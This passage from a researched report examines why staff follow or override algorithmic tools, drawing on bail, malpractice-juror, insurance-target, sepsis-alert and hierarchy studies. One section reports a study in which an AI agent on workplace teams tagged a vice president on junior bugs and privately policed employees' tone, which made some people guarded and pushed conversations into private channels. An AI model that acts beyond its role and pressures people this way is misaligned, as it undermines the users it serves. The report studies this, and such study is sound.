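Albright tested this on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. In one design, difference-in-differences, Albright compared the change among low- and moderate-risk cases with the change among high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent, with increases at every score from 0 to 13.

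The other design looked only at defendants close to a cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is almost as risky as one with 14, but only the first got the recommendation. The judge also heard "moderate" for the first and "high" for the second, and prior felony convictions were more common at 14 points. Those differences existed before the law changed, so Albright took the gap in lenient bail after the change and subtracted the gap from before it. The first row below gives the result in percentage points.

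| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high, where the law created a difference in recommendation | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Between low and moderate, where it did not | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of them may have been hearing it for the first time. At the low-moderate cut-off (second row), the earlier gap was 80 percent as large as the later one, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent, the effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and the original 6.2 percentage points. Judges granted lenient bail to only 16 percent of defendants with a risk score of 14, so this is a relative increase of 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases.

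Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from the "low risk" label, but the share of these people given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

This is good evidence that the recommendation influenced judges beyond giving them information. It is weaker evidence that the extra effect came from liability, because Albright had no measure of what judges feared. They may have deferred to the legislature out of respect, or followed the recommendation to avoid having to give a reason. The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. During New York City's bail reforms, for example, judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The data from before the law also cover less than three months, so the estimates for marginal cases are imprecise. Liability still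 explains the results better than new information does, and an evaluator could test that explanation by asking judges what they expect to happen after each kind of mistake.

The tool was a checklist from 2011, far simpler than a current AI system, but the argument about blame does not depend on how the tool works. Albright cites earlier research on sentencing guidelines, where clerical errors made some recommendations too high or too low and the mistaken figures still affected the sentences.

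### Judges before an election

If the consequences of a visible mistake matter to judges, they should follow a tool more when the public is watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, they were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and there was little change in how often defendants missed court or committed new offences.

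The tool did not become more accurate in the weeks before an election, so better information is an unlikely explanation. A judge who releases a defendant the tool rated dangerous takes a personal risk, which is greatest when an opponent can use the case in a campaign. Judges may also become harsher before elections with or without a tool. An evaluator who found a similar pattern could check whether judges also detained more low-risk defendants, which would suggest that they had become harsher in general.

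The result suggests that scrutiny does not necessarily make people use a tool well. Voters notice a released defendant who commits a crime much more readily than a detained defendant who would not have committed one, so their scrutiny makes only one of the outcomes in the table worse for the judge.

### What mock jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

A malpractice suit is one of the main risks for doctors when they follow or override an AI tool. Few suits over medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases.

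Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 people two cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan and the patient was suing. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives these results for a missed brain bleed:

| What the jurors read about AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
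| The AI missed it too, with a figure for how often its "all clear" is wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Almost 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but half of the jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had followed a wrong "all clear," compared with about three-quarters when the radiologist had overridden a correct warning. False alarms have almost no consequences for the radiologist. A radiologist who follows one orders another test, and the patient bears the worry and much of the expense. A radiologist who correctly dismisses one spares the patient that trouble, but nobody will notice. Agreeing with every warning is therefore the safest course for the radiologist, even though it could mean many needless tests.

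Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment by the same team, in which 282 mock jurors considered the same brain bleed and the AI always found it. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's warning, nearly 75 percent of jurors said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. That fell to 53 percent when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the warning. A second reading takes time, so a hospital that adopted this routine would be trading radiologists' time for lower legal risk. Jurors may see the first reading as proof that the radiologist thought independently, but the experiment did not test their reasons.

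Other experiments suggest that overriding does not always carry a penalty. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave 1,202 American adults, 248 German doctors and 1,358 German adults a chemotherapy case. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American juries decide whether care was reasonable. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

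| The AI recommended | The doctor | Dose given | American adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | Unusual | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | Unusual | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

In all three groups, rejecting standard advice looked clearly worse than accepting it, but accepting and rejecting unusual advice did not differ significantly. A doctor who overrides an unusual recommendation to follow normal practice seems to lose little.

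Americans gave the doctor in the story 0.42 points more when the AI had agreed with the dose, whether that dose was standard or unusual. German adults gave 0.30 points more for agreement on a standard dose but only 0.07 more on an unusual one. German doctors gave more credit for agreement on an unusual dose (0.76 points) than on a standard one (0.24 points, which was not statistically significant). The hospital AI's recommendation seems to have made an unusual treatment as acceptable to these doctors as the usual one. Only about 60 German doctors read each version of the story, so their averages are the least certain.

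### Whether these experiments predict real verdicts

Nobody has yet been able to check the experiments against a body of real verdicts, because most malpractice cases end in private settlements and those that go to trial take years. The reason to trust the experiments is that their results recur. In 2023, Tacconelli and colleagues found the same basic pattern among Americans that an earlier team had published in 2021, and in two tests of the brain-bleed case, about three-quarters of jurors sided against a radiologist who had overridden the AI.

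That shows that people respond consistently to the written case, but a trial differs from a written case. Real jurors hear experts for both sides, may spend days on the evidence, and have to reach a verdict together. Expert testimony could shrink the effect, since a single figure about the AI's errors swayed many mock jurors. In the chemotherapy case, participants also had to accept that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which a real patient usually has to prove.

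Deliberation could instead enlarge the effect. Suppose twelve jurors form their opinions independently, each with a 53 percent chance of siding with the patient. About 47 percent of juries will start with a majority for the patient. If each juror's chance is 75 percent, 95 percent of juries will. If juries usually decide the way their initial majority leaned, raising each juror's chance of siding with the patient by 22 points would raise the share of verdicts for the patient by 48 points.

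The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence about which decisions attract more blame, but not about a doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit. That chance also depends on how often patients are harmed and how often they sue, which the experiments didn't measure.

To explain what staff do now, an evaluator needs to know what they believe about lawsuits, and doctors may hold beliefs about liability that no court has ruled on. The evaluator could describe the brain-bleed case in a short survey, ask the hospital's radiologists how a jury would decide it, and compare their answers with how often they override the AI's warnings. If the radiologists who most fear a lawsuit override the warnings at least as often as the others, that fear is probably not what stops radiologists from overriding.

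### A target of one percent

Many employees have to meet a target, though most will never face a jury. The best-documented example involves nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days an older patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with six million earlier patients. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which the American insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020 and later renamed.

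Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the company in 2023, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces their articles. According to STAT, naviHealth's case managers collected a patient's records, ran the algorithm and decided whether to ask for more days. A company doctor made the final decision. Internal documents show that the 2022 target for case managers was to keep their patients' total stay within 3 percent of the total the algorithm predicted. The 2023 target was less than 1 percent.

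A case manager in one of the articles had 27 patients. If the algorithm had predicted 17 days for each, as it did for one, the total would have been 459 days and the 1 percent allowance would have been less than five days. One patient who needed an extra week would have exceeded it unless another patient went home early.

The case manager's table is unusual because an extension counts against the target whether or not the patient needs it, so a correct override hurts the case manager as much as a mistaken one. Following a wrong prediction does the case manager little harm unless the patient appeals. Appeals typically added several days to the stay and led managers to ask what had gone wrong. If the table is right, case managers will seldom ask for extensions, however good their judgement.

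Former employees likewise told STAT that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, and that the company refused most of the extensions they requested. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, lost her job as a case manager after missing several goals, including the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines. In 2021, staff complained internally about doctors who had cut off patients still on intravenous antibiotics.

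UnitedHealth told STAT that it does not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to use it that way. It said medical directors make such decisions under the rules of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1 percent target was one of several measures, relied on company-wide data and did not apply to any individual patient's care. Supervisors looked into the reasons when the target was missed.

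These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a doctor can make every final decision while a target discourages staff from sending up the cases that should change the doctor's mind. But the employees' evidence comes from a few people, most of them anonymous, and the documents show the target but not how often managers punished anyone for missing it. An evaluator inside the company could compare requests for extensions for equally ill patients before and after the target changed from 3 percent to 1 percent.

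### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and no court has yet decided whether their allegations are true. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let claims for breach of contract proceed, as Clough (2025) reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*. The judge dismissed most of the others.

The families have since won access to many of the records an evaluator would want. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, reports that an order of 9 March 2026 covers performance evaluations and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors, as well as documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict. The judge refused access to the algorithm's source code and to the disciplinary records of all employees.

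In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. In August, UnitedHealth's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) sought to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. On 1 September, Elkins's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed this, gave the families another month to name their experts and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines, so the dates set in May may have moved. UnitedHealth's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, denied any liability.

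Reports of the case often mention a "90 percent error rate" for the algorithm. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) traces the figure to the families' complaint, which alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed and that about 90 percent of the appealed denials were overturned. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure cannot show how often the algorithm was wrong. The low appeal rate matters for the cost table because a case manager who follows a wrong prediction will seldom hear about it.

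### Targets for using AI

A newer kind of target measures whether staff use AI at all. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees in an April 2025 memo that using AI well was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Later that year, according to Business Insider, Meta told staff that it would consider their "AI-driven impact" in their reviews for 2026. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the consulting firm Accenture was counting some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools and would consider AI use when deciding promotions.

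The effect of such a target on overriding depends on what the employer counts. If the target is a number of log-ins, an employee can meet it by opening the tool every morning and rejecting everything it produces. A target for the share of work that AI completes is more like naviHealth's, because each rejected output counts against the employee even when the output was wrong. None of these reports shows whether employees accepted more errors as a result. An evaluator could find out by giving a planted-error test to teams with and without the target.

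Employers can also reward the result that the tool is supposed to improve. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review describes 15 AI tools at Duke Health, an American hospital group. One identified emergency patients with a low-risk blood clot in the lung, who could safely go home. The hospital had judged emergency doctors mainly on how well they dealt with common, acute problems, so doctors gained little from finding these patients. Managers added a measure of how well doctors identified and managed low-risk clots. A doctor who correctly rejects the tool's advice does well on such a measure, but would not do well on a measure of how often doctors agree with the tool.

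Existing targets can also cause under-reliance. At an online retailer in the same article, an AI tool picked out promising job applicants. Recruiters often ignored its suggestions because they wanted to find large numbers of candidates with rare technical skills, and few applicants had them. Applicants were more likely than other candidates to accept an offer, but this benefited the company and the interviewers rather than the recruiters. An evaluator who looked only at the recruiters' attitudes to AI might have blamed algorithm aversion.

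### What people have to answer for

How carefully staff check a tool depends partly on what they are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this with students on a simulated flight task. Some students expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, while others had to answer for something narrower, such as their response times, or for nothing. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events that the aid failed to flag and followed fewer of its wrong prompts. Accountability for other things did not have the same benefit.

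The result seems to conflict with the earlier experiment on professional pilots, in which accountability made no significant difference. This may be because pilots already feel answerable for a flight, so an experimenter's request adds little. The students also risked only an awkward conversation, and their experimenter had no interest in whether they agreed with the aid. At work, the person asking for the justification may have such an interest, for example because they bought the tool or set the quota.

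The bank's officers are accountable too, but mostly for their overrides. An officer spends two hours explaining a bad loan approved on the tool's advice, and twelve hours explaining the same loan approved against it. To find out which kind of accountability a workplace has, an evaluator can take twenty decisions that went wrong, ten where the employee followed the tool and ten where the employee overrode it, and count how many in each group led a manager to ask for an explanation.

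## Finding out whether junior staff can contradict the tool

Even if a hospital never punished anyone for a wrong override, a junior nurse might follow a bad alert because a senior colleague had already accepted it. How reluctant the nurse is to object depends partly on the authority gradient, or difference in rank, between the two. The term comes from aviation, where researchers in the 1970s used it for cockpits in which the captain so far outranked the rest of the crew that they hesitated to correct him. The usual example is the 1977 collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. One of KLM's most senior captains began his take-off while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, the captain emphatically said yes, and nobody questioned him further.

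In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a caller posing as a doctor telephone 22 nurses on their wards and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. The nurses had never met this doctor, yet observers had to stop 21 of them from giving the drug. When Rank and Jacobson tried something similar in 1977, with a drug the nurses knew and colleagues they could consult, only two of 18 were ready to obey. The second experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. In a workplace with an AI tool, it is worth checking both whether junior staff understand the outputs and whether they have someone to consult, because a junior who has neither advantage is in much the same position as Hofling's nurses.

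Once a branch manager has accepted a tool's score, an officer who disputes it is also disputing the manager. Rank also matters when a junior person receives the output but only a senior one can act. The junior then has to persuade the senior to act on a correct output or go against a wrong one. The UC Davis nurse, for example, said she needed a doctor's approval to go against the tool.

### The sepsis alert at St. Rose

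Both problems arose within a few minutes at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026). A few years ago, Adam Hart, a nurse who has worked there for 14 years, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to put the woman in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

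Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the usual large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

In the magazine's account, the system only flagged possible sepsis, although a retelling on a nursing website has the headline *AI Told a Nurse to Load a Dialysis Patient with Fluids*. The protocol called for fluids after such a flag, and the charge nurse ordered Hart to follow it. So when Hart objected, he was contradicting someone who outranked him on that shift and was defending the alert.

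Hart was well placed to object. The catheter was plain to see, so he didn't need to know how the algorithm worked or argue about its accuracy. He could explain the danger in a sentence, and he was experienced enough to hold out after a direct instruction. But refusing could only stop the fluids. The woman still needed treatment for her blood pressure, which Hart couldn't prescribe. The doctor could, and also outranked the charge nurse on treatment.

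If Hart had obeyed, the woman might have developed the life-threatening complication he feared. If he had refused with no doctor in earshot, the charge nurse could have given the job to somebody else, or they could have kept arguing while the woman's blood pressure stayed dangerously low. Nobody called the doctor over, so the good result depended partly on the doctor happening to be close enough to hear. An evaluator at St. Rose should ask what a nurse is supposed to do when the same disagreement happens with no doctor nearby, such as at four in the morning.

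This account comes from Hart, and the hospital would not discuss the case. A spokesperson said AI was one of many tools that support staff judgement and do not supersede it. The magazine does not report whether the woman had sepsis, but she may well have, since low blood pressure is one of the signs. If she did, the alert was right but the treatment attached to it was wrong for her, and a log that counted completed protocol steps could record Hart's refusal as a failure to follow a correct alert.

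### When a nurse has to convince a doctor

At Duke University Hospital, nurses had to persuade doctors to act on alerts from Sepsis Watch, a deep learning tool that identified patients who had sepsis or were likely to develop it. Its developers describe its origins in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019). Clinicians there blamed most failures of sepsis treatment on poor follow-up rather than missed detection. The federal measure of good sepsis care requires dozens of steps in the six hours after detection. More than 40 percent of the hospital's cases emerged in the emergency department, and the average time from admission to sepsis was about two hours. A prediction therefore helped little unless somebody got a doctor to act on it quickly.

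The hospital's rapid-response nurses watched the Sepsis Watch screen and telephoned emergency doctors about patients at high risk. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied these nurses for *Repairing Innovation* (2020). The calls reversed the usual roles, because a nurse who had not seen the patient was telling a doctor, perhaps a stranger, what might be wrong with somebody already in the doctor's care. Nurses learned to read the patient's chart before they called, and to choose their moment and wording so that the doctor would listen. Elish and Watkins regard this as skilled work on which the tool depended, although a diagram of the system would show only a phone call. Their evidence is qualitative, so it cannot show how many patients got faster treatment because a nurse handled a call well.

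*It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025), a study with University Hospitals in Cleveland, examines how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect doctors' compliance with the hospital's process for treating sepsis. If a doctor's compliance depends on what the nurse did first, a hospital that compares doctors' compliance rates may be crediting or blaming some of them for their nurses' work. An evaluator should record both the nurse's and the doctor's response to each alert, with the times.

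*Value of Algorithm-Enabled Process Innovation*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, examined a rule-based sepsis alert that a large American hospital system introduced in different units at different times. The researchers compared patients in units that had the alert with similar patients who would have triggered it had it been in place. The risk of dying from sepsis was 45 percent lower with the alert, equivalent to 181 lives among 3,739 sepsis patients. The hospitals had also streamlined communication and standardised treatment, so the reduction wasn't due to the algorithm alone. The benefit shrank when a unit was unusually busy or had seen more false alerts, and it faded over time. One plausible reason is that a nurse who has rung a doctor about several false alarms finds the next call harder to make, though tired or distracted doctors could produce the same pattern.

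An alert can also strengthen a junior's case. Nurses at Mount Sinai Hospital who suspected sepsis from vital signs alone used to meet "push-back" from busy doctors, a nursing director told CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal. After the hospital introduced an electronic alert, staff were less apprehensive about calling someone more senior. The alert lent them the kind of authority that had made it difficult for Hart to object. Nurses' suspicions are also worth hearing. *Detecting sepsis* reports that nurses suspected infection earlier than doctors did in patients who later went to intensive care, possibly because nurses spend much more time at the bedside.

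Some hospitals have removed the need for staff to persuade a doctor to act on an alert. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of an alert that called the rapid-response team automatically. The team turned out more often and fewer inpatients died, although this association doesn't prove that the automatic calls prevented deaths. Automatic calls help a nurse who agrees with the alert but would struggle to get a doctor's attention, but they help less when the nurse thinks the alert is wrong, because the team is already on its way.

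A trial called SEPTIC should give better evidence on how much the recipient's rank matters. It compares sending the alert to the nurse, the prescriber, both or neither, according to its record on Syfrah, a website that lists trials. The researchers will count how many patients get a lactate test, two blood cultures and new intravenous antimicrobial drugs within three hours. If alerts to nurses alone worked about as well as alerts to prescribers alone, that would suggest nurses in those hospitals can usually get a prescriber to act.

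### Bankers who each saw half of the analysis

Rank can also leave nobody with enough knowledge to contradict a tool. Callen Anthony did fieldwork among junior and senior investment bankers for *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (2021). Where the bankers divided the work by rank, juniors gathered data and ran the analytical software, and seniors interpreted the results. Neither group looked closely at the software's assumptions.

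Suppose the software values a company by comparing it with ten others, one of which has just sold half its business. The junior might notice the sale but not know that the valuation depends heavily on that company. The senior would know which comparisons mattered but wouldn't see the underlying data. Having the two go through one valuation together, from raw data to final figure, would take some of the senior's time, but it would help more than permission to speak up, since this junior doesn't know there is anything to say.

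Anthony's paper is a field study of how bankers worked, so it doesn't give an error rate for each way of dividing the work. But it gives evaluators another explanation to check when juniors never object. Juniors may be afraid to, but their part of the job may also be too narrow for them to recognise a mistake.

### An AI agent without a clear rank

The bankers knew who outranked whom, but colleagues may not agree on that when an AI agent joins their team's chat and assigns work. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of such an agent in more than 20 teams at a large technology company. The agent could file bugs, schedule meetings, edit documents and comment on people's behaviour without being asked. It gave more than 11,000 responses over five months. The researchers, who all work at Google, interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

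One person compared the agent's position to that of an intern taking instructions from nine people. The agent took little account of rank, and tagged one team's vice president in 16 engineering bugs that were the responsibility of much more junior staff. Some staff thought of it as an apprentice and disliked it telling them what to do. Others wanted it to be less deferential. One manager could imagine behaving badly in the team chat when no colleague was willing to object, and thought it would be good if the agent objected.

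In one case the agent helped an employee's work get past the hierarchy. The employee had posted a design document that got lost in the chat. A month later, a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document. The agent found this one, and the lead approved it.

But the agent also made some people more guarded. It sent them private messages about the tone of what they had written, and one person felt they had to be "super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints. People moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to private channels. Another employee noticed that colleagues no longer answered requests for help in the chat if the agent had replied, because they assumed it was dealing with the problem. An evaluator who read only the shared chat could mistake this silence for agreement.

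How the agent was introduced affected how people treated it. One person who felt that it had been "thrust upon us" resented almost everything it did unprompted. Another didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages from it, even though the system required each team to list the people who had agreed. A team administrator set up that list, so the whole team could appear to have agreed when only the administrator had decided.

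Eleven of the 17 people interviewed were software engineers. The agent's developers are among the paper's authors, though they saw only anonymised quotations and final findings. The study is good evidence that an agent's rank can be unsettled, but it didn't measure how often people left the agent's mistakes uncorrected, so it is weak evidence about how often an unsettled rank leads to errors.

If staff are afraid to disagree, an AI system could in principle disagree for them. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tried this with 96 people in South Korea, in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Some groups had no AI. In others, an AI system posted its own arguments against the emerging majority view. In the rest, it also reworded private messages from the junior and posted them as its own.

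The junior's messages increased participation, but juniors in those groups felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, so the juniors watched the group ignore their views. Juniors felt less marginalised when the AI made only its own arguments. Across all the groups, 80 percent of decisions went the way the seniors preferred, and neither version of the AI was enough to change that. This contrasts with the sepsis alert at Mount Sinai, perhaps because a hospital had backed that alert, whereas the seniors in the experiment had no reason to defer to the AI. Juniors probably gain authority from a tool only if their organisation has backed it.

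### Separate interviews, one disputed output and a test

Senior staff are poor judges of whether juniors can object. The review *Conflict in intensive care units* (Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors consistently rate their collaboration with nurses better than the nurses do, and infers that doctors probably underestimate the conflict their colleagues experience. The evaluator should therefore interview each rank separately, and preferably not send a senior doctor to interview the nurses.

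Evaluators can ask junior staff about the last output that seemed wrong, whom they told and what that person did, and ask senior staff about the last time a junior questioned an output. If eight of ten nurses remember keeping a doubt to themselves in the past month and all the doctors say that nurses always speak up, the doctors may still be sincere, because they never heard those doubts.

The evaluator can then follow one disputed output up the chain of command, noting at each step what the person knew, what they were allowed to do, whom they told and how long it took. At St. Rose this would show that Hart had seen the catheter and could refuse the order but not replace it. It would not show whether the charge nurse knew that the protocol allowed exceptions, so the evaluator should ask her. Recorded overrides are objections that succeeded, so at least some cases should come from interviews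 with junior staff, who can describe objections that failed.

Evaluators can use logs to compare overrides by rank and by shift. Suppose nurses override 12 percent of alerts by day and 5 percent at night. They may be reluctant to wake a doctor, but the night shift could also have sicker patients or newer nurses. Comparing how the same nurses respond to similar alerts on both shifts rules out some of these explanations. Comparisons between ranks require the same care, because a difference may reflect skill, as it seemed to in the ear-disease study.

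A planted-error test can separate the effect of rank from these other differences. The imaginary bank could show its officers the same wrong scores with and without a note that the branch manager has accepted them. Each officer would first mark privately whether the score looked wrong and then decide the application. Suppose that, for every ten wrong scores, the results are as follows:

| | Officers privately doubt | Officers override |
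|---|---|---|
| No note from the manager | 8 | 7 |
| Manager has accepted the score, branch X | 8 | 3 |
| Manager has accepted the score, branch Y | 4 | 3 |

The two branches have the same number of overrides for different reasons. Officers in branch X still see the errors but won't contradict the manager, while the manager's approval has convinced officers in branch Y that the scores are right. A way to object without the manager's knowledge might help in branch X, but in branch Y it would be better to have officers record their opinion before they learn the manager's.

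The test should include correct scores with the same note. An experienced manager's approval is usually some evidence that a score is correct, so it is sensible for officers to give it some weight. The bank should worry if the note makes officers miss many more errors without preventing many needless overrides.

### Whether a flatter team would do better

Ward A, the imaginary ward that ended with twice as many errors as its tool, suggests that juniors should not be free to override the tool on their own. Suppose its junior staff doubt as many outputs as the ward overrode, 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 180 of the 900 right ones. When they take a doubt to a senior, the senior agrees with 75 percent of the justified doubts and 10 percent of the mistaken ones. Following a wrong output and overriding a right one count as equally serious errors.

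| | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overridden | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the tool | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Juniors override whenever they have a doubt | 80 | 180 | 200 |
| Juniors raise every doubt and seniors decide | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| Juniors raise half their doubts and seniors decide | 30 | 9 | 79 |

The flat arrangement is the worst of the four. Hierarchy does well here because the seniors filter out most of the mistaken doubts. It does best when the juniors report every doubt, although the seniors then have to consider 260 doubts for every 1,000 cases. The result would change if the seniors were no better than the juniors at judging outputs, or if they rejected objections to protect their own standing. Where waiting is dangerous, a junior may need the power to stop an action immediately and leave the final decision to a senior.

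Research on teams offers only modest support for the idea that disagreement is good in itself. Jabaley and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which disagreement about the task had only a weak overall association with team performance. It helped more when it didn't turn into personal conflict, when the team ranked high in the organisation, and when researchers measured the quality of a particular decision. A ward nurse's disagreement with a doctor may meet only the last of these conditions.

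Hierarchy can also protect the person who objects. Once the doctor at St. Rose ordered dopamine, Hart, the nurse, was carrying out a doctor's order instead of defying a protocol. Junior doctors in the intensive-care simulation asked for a second opinion much more often than senior ones, which was a reasonable way to draw on people who knew more. The evaluator can look for this protection by asking what happened to the last junior who was wrong. Others will probably raise their doubts if a senior shared the responsibility, but a junior who had to explain the mistake alone may have learned to keep quiet.

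### Whether training people to speak up works

After accidents such as Tenerife, airlines developed crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, juniors to voice concerns clearly and captains to invite those concerns. Hospitals have adapted it, with mixed results. Jabaley and colleagues cite one intensive-care unit that had fewer serious complications and deaths after such training, and a large programme for surgical teams that was associated with lower mortality. But a controlled trial at several intensive-care sites found no effect on clinicians' behaviour or patients' outcomes. The successful programmes also combined several changes, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from people challenging one another.

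Training in speaking up also had disappointing results in one trial. Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to a simulation workshop or a control group. When a surgeon, a nurse or another anaesthetist then did something questionable in a simulated operation, the workshop group was not significantly more likely to challenge it. Participants said they were held back by uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and fear of repercussions, among other things. A course may teach people what to say without removing any of these obstacles. An AI tool could easily add to the uncertainty, since junior staff may not know what information its output was based on.

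Changing the routine may therefore work better than a course alone. Jabaley and colleagues report that conflict was less common in intensive-care units that held regular staff meetings, though well-run units may simply hold more meetings. Hatfield (2025) reports that nurses and doctors at Our Lady of the Lake Health in Louisiana added two questions for nurses to the emergency department's electronic sepsis alert process. Answering a question on the screen takes less nerve than interrupting a doctor, because the hospital has asked the nurse to do it. A team can also appoint somebody to argue against the tool's output. This improves decisions in controlled studies, but most of them were not about medicine.

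A hospital that still wants to try training could give it to nurses and doctors together on half its wards, then run the same planted-error test on every ward one month and six months later. In some test cases, a senior colleague should follow a script and accept the wrong output first. Asking nurses whether they feel more confident would be cheaper but would not show whether they contradict the doctor.

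## Finding out what colleagues and the profession expect

Staff who could safely contradict a senior colleague may still follow a wrong output because everyone around them does. A new officer at the imaginary bank might notice in the first week that colleagues accept almost every score. Psychologists call this kind of pattern in what other people do a descriptive norm. An injunctive norm is what other people approve of, which may be quite different. The same officers might admire a colleague who catches a bad score, or they might grumble that overrides hold up the queue. The bank may also have put its expectations in writing, for example by instructing officers in a credit manual to judge every application for themselves.

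An evaluator needs to know which of these is holding people back, because the remedies differ. If most officers approve of overriding but each believes the others don't, the bank could show them the results of an anonymous survey. If most disapprove because each override leaves more files for everyone else, the survey would only confirm it, and the bank would have to deal with the workload. Rewriting the manual probably wouldn't help in either case.

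### Observation, vignettes and documents

Observation and logs are the best evidence of what colleagues do. Interviews are less reliable, especially about AI that staff choose for themselves. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, reports that many workers conceal their use of such AI. It is still worth asking officers how often they think their colleagues override the tool and comparing their guesses with the logs. If a branch overrides 10 percent of scores and its officers guess 2 percent, they may be conforming to a norm that doesn't exist. Recent arrivals are especially useful to interview because they have just had to work out what is normal and may remember how another branch did things.

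Approval is harder to observe, but a vignette (a short invented case) can reveal it. The officers might read that the tool recommended approving a bakery's application and that an officer called Sam thought the income figures looked too high. Half of them then read that Sam declined the application, and half that Sam approved it anyway. Everyone rates Sam's competence from 1 to 7 and guesses how most colleagues would rate it. The difference in ratings between the two versions shows whether officers think better of someone who overrides the tool. Comparing the guesses with the actual ratings shows whether officers misjudge their colleagues' views.

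A single branch is usually too small for this. If ratings vary by about 1.6 points, as they did in a study of clinicians described below, 20 officers per version would probably be enough to detect a two-point difference but could easily miss a one-point one. The evaluator can pool several branches, but that makes differences between them harder to see.

The evaluator reads the employer's policies and the profession's guidelines, noting whether each one mentions the tool or only the decision. The evaluator should also ask staff what they think these documents require, since people can disagree about this, as the nurse and the hospital did at UC Davis.

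Finally, the evaluator can compare sites that have the same tool and the same written standards. Neither the tool nor the standards alone can explain why people at one of these sites follow the tool more than people at another.

### 584,379 recommendations to dialysis doctors

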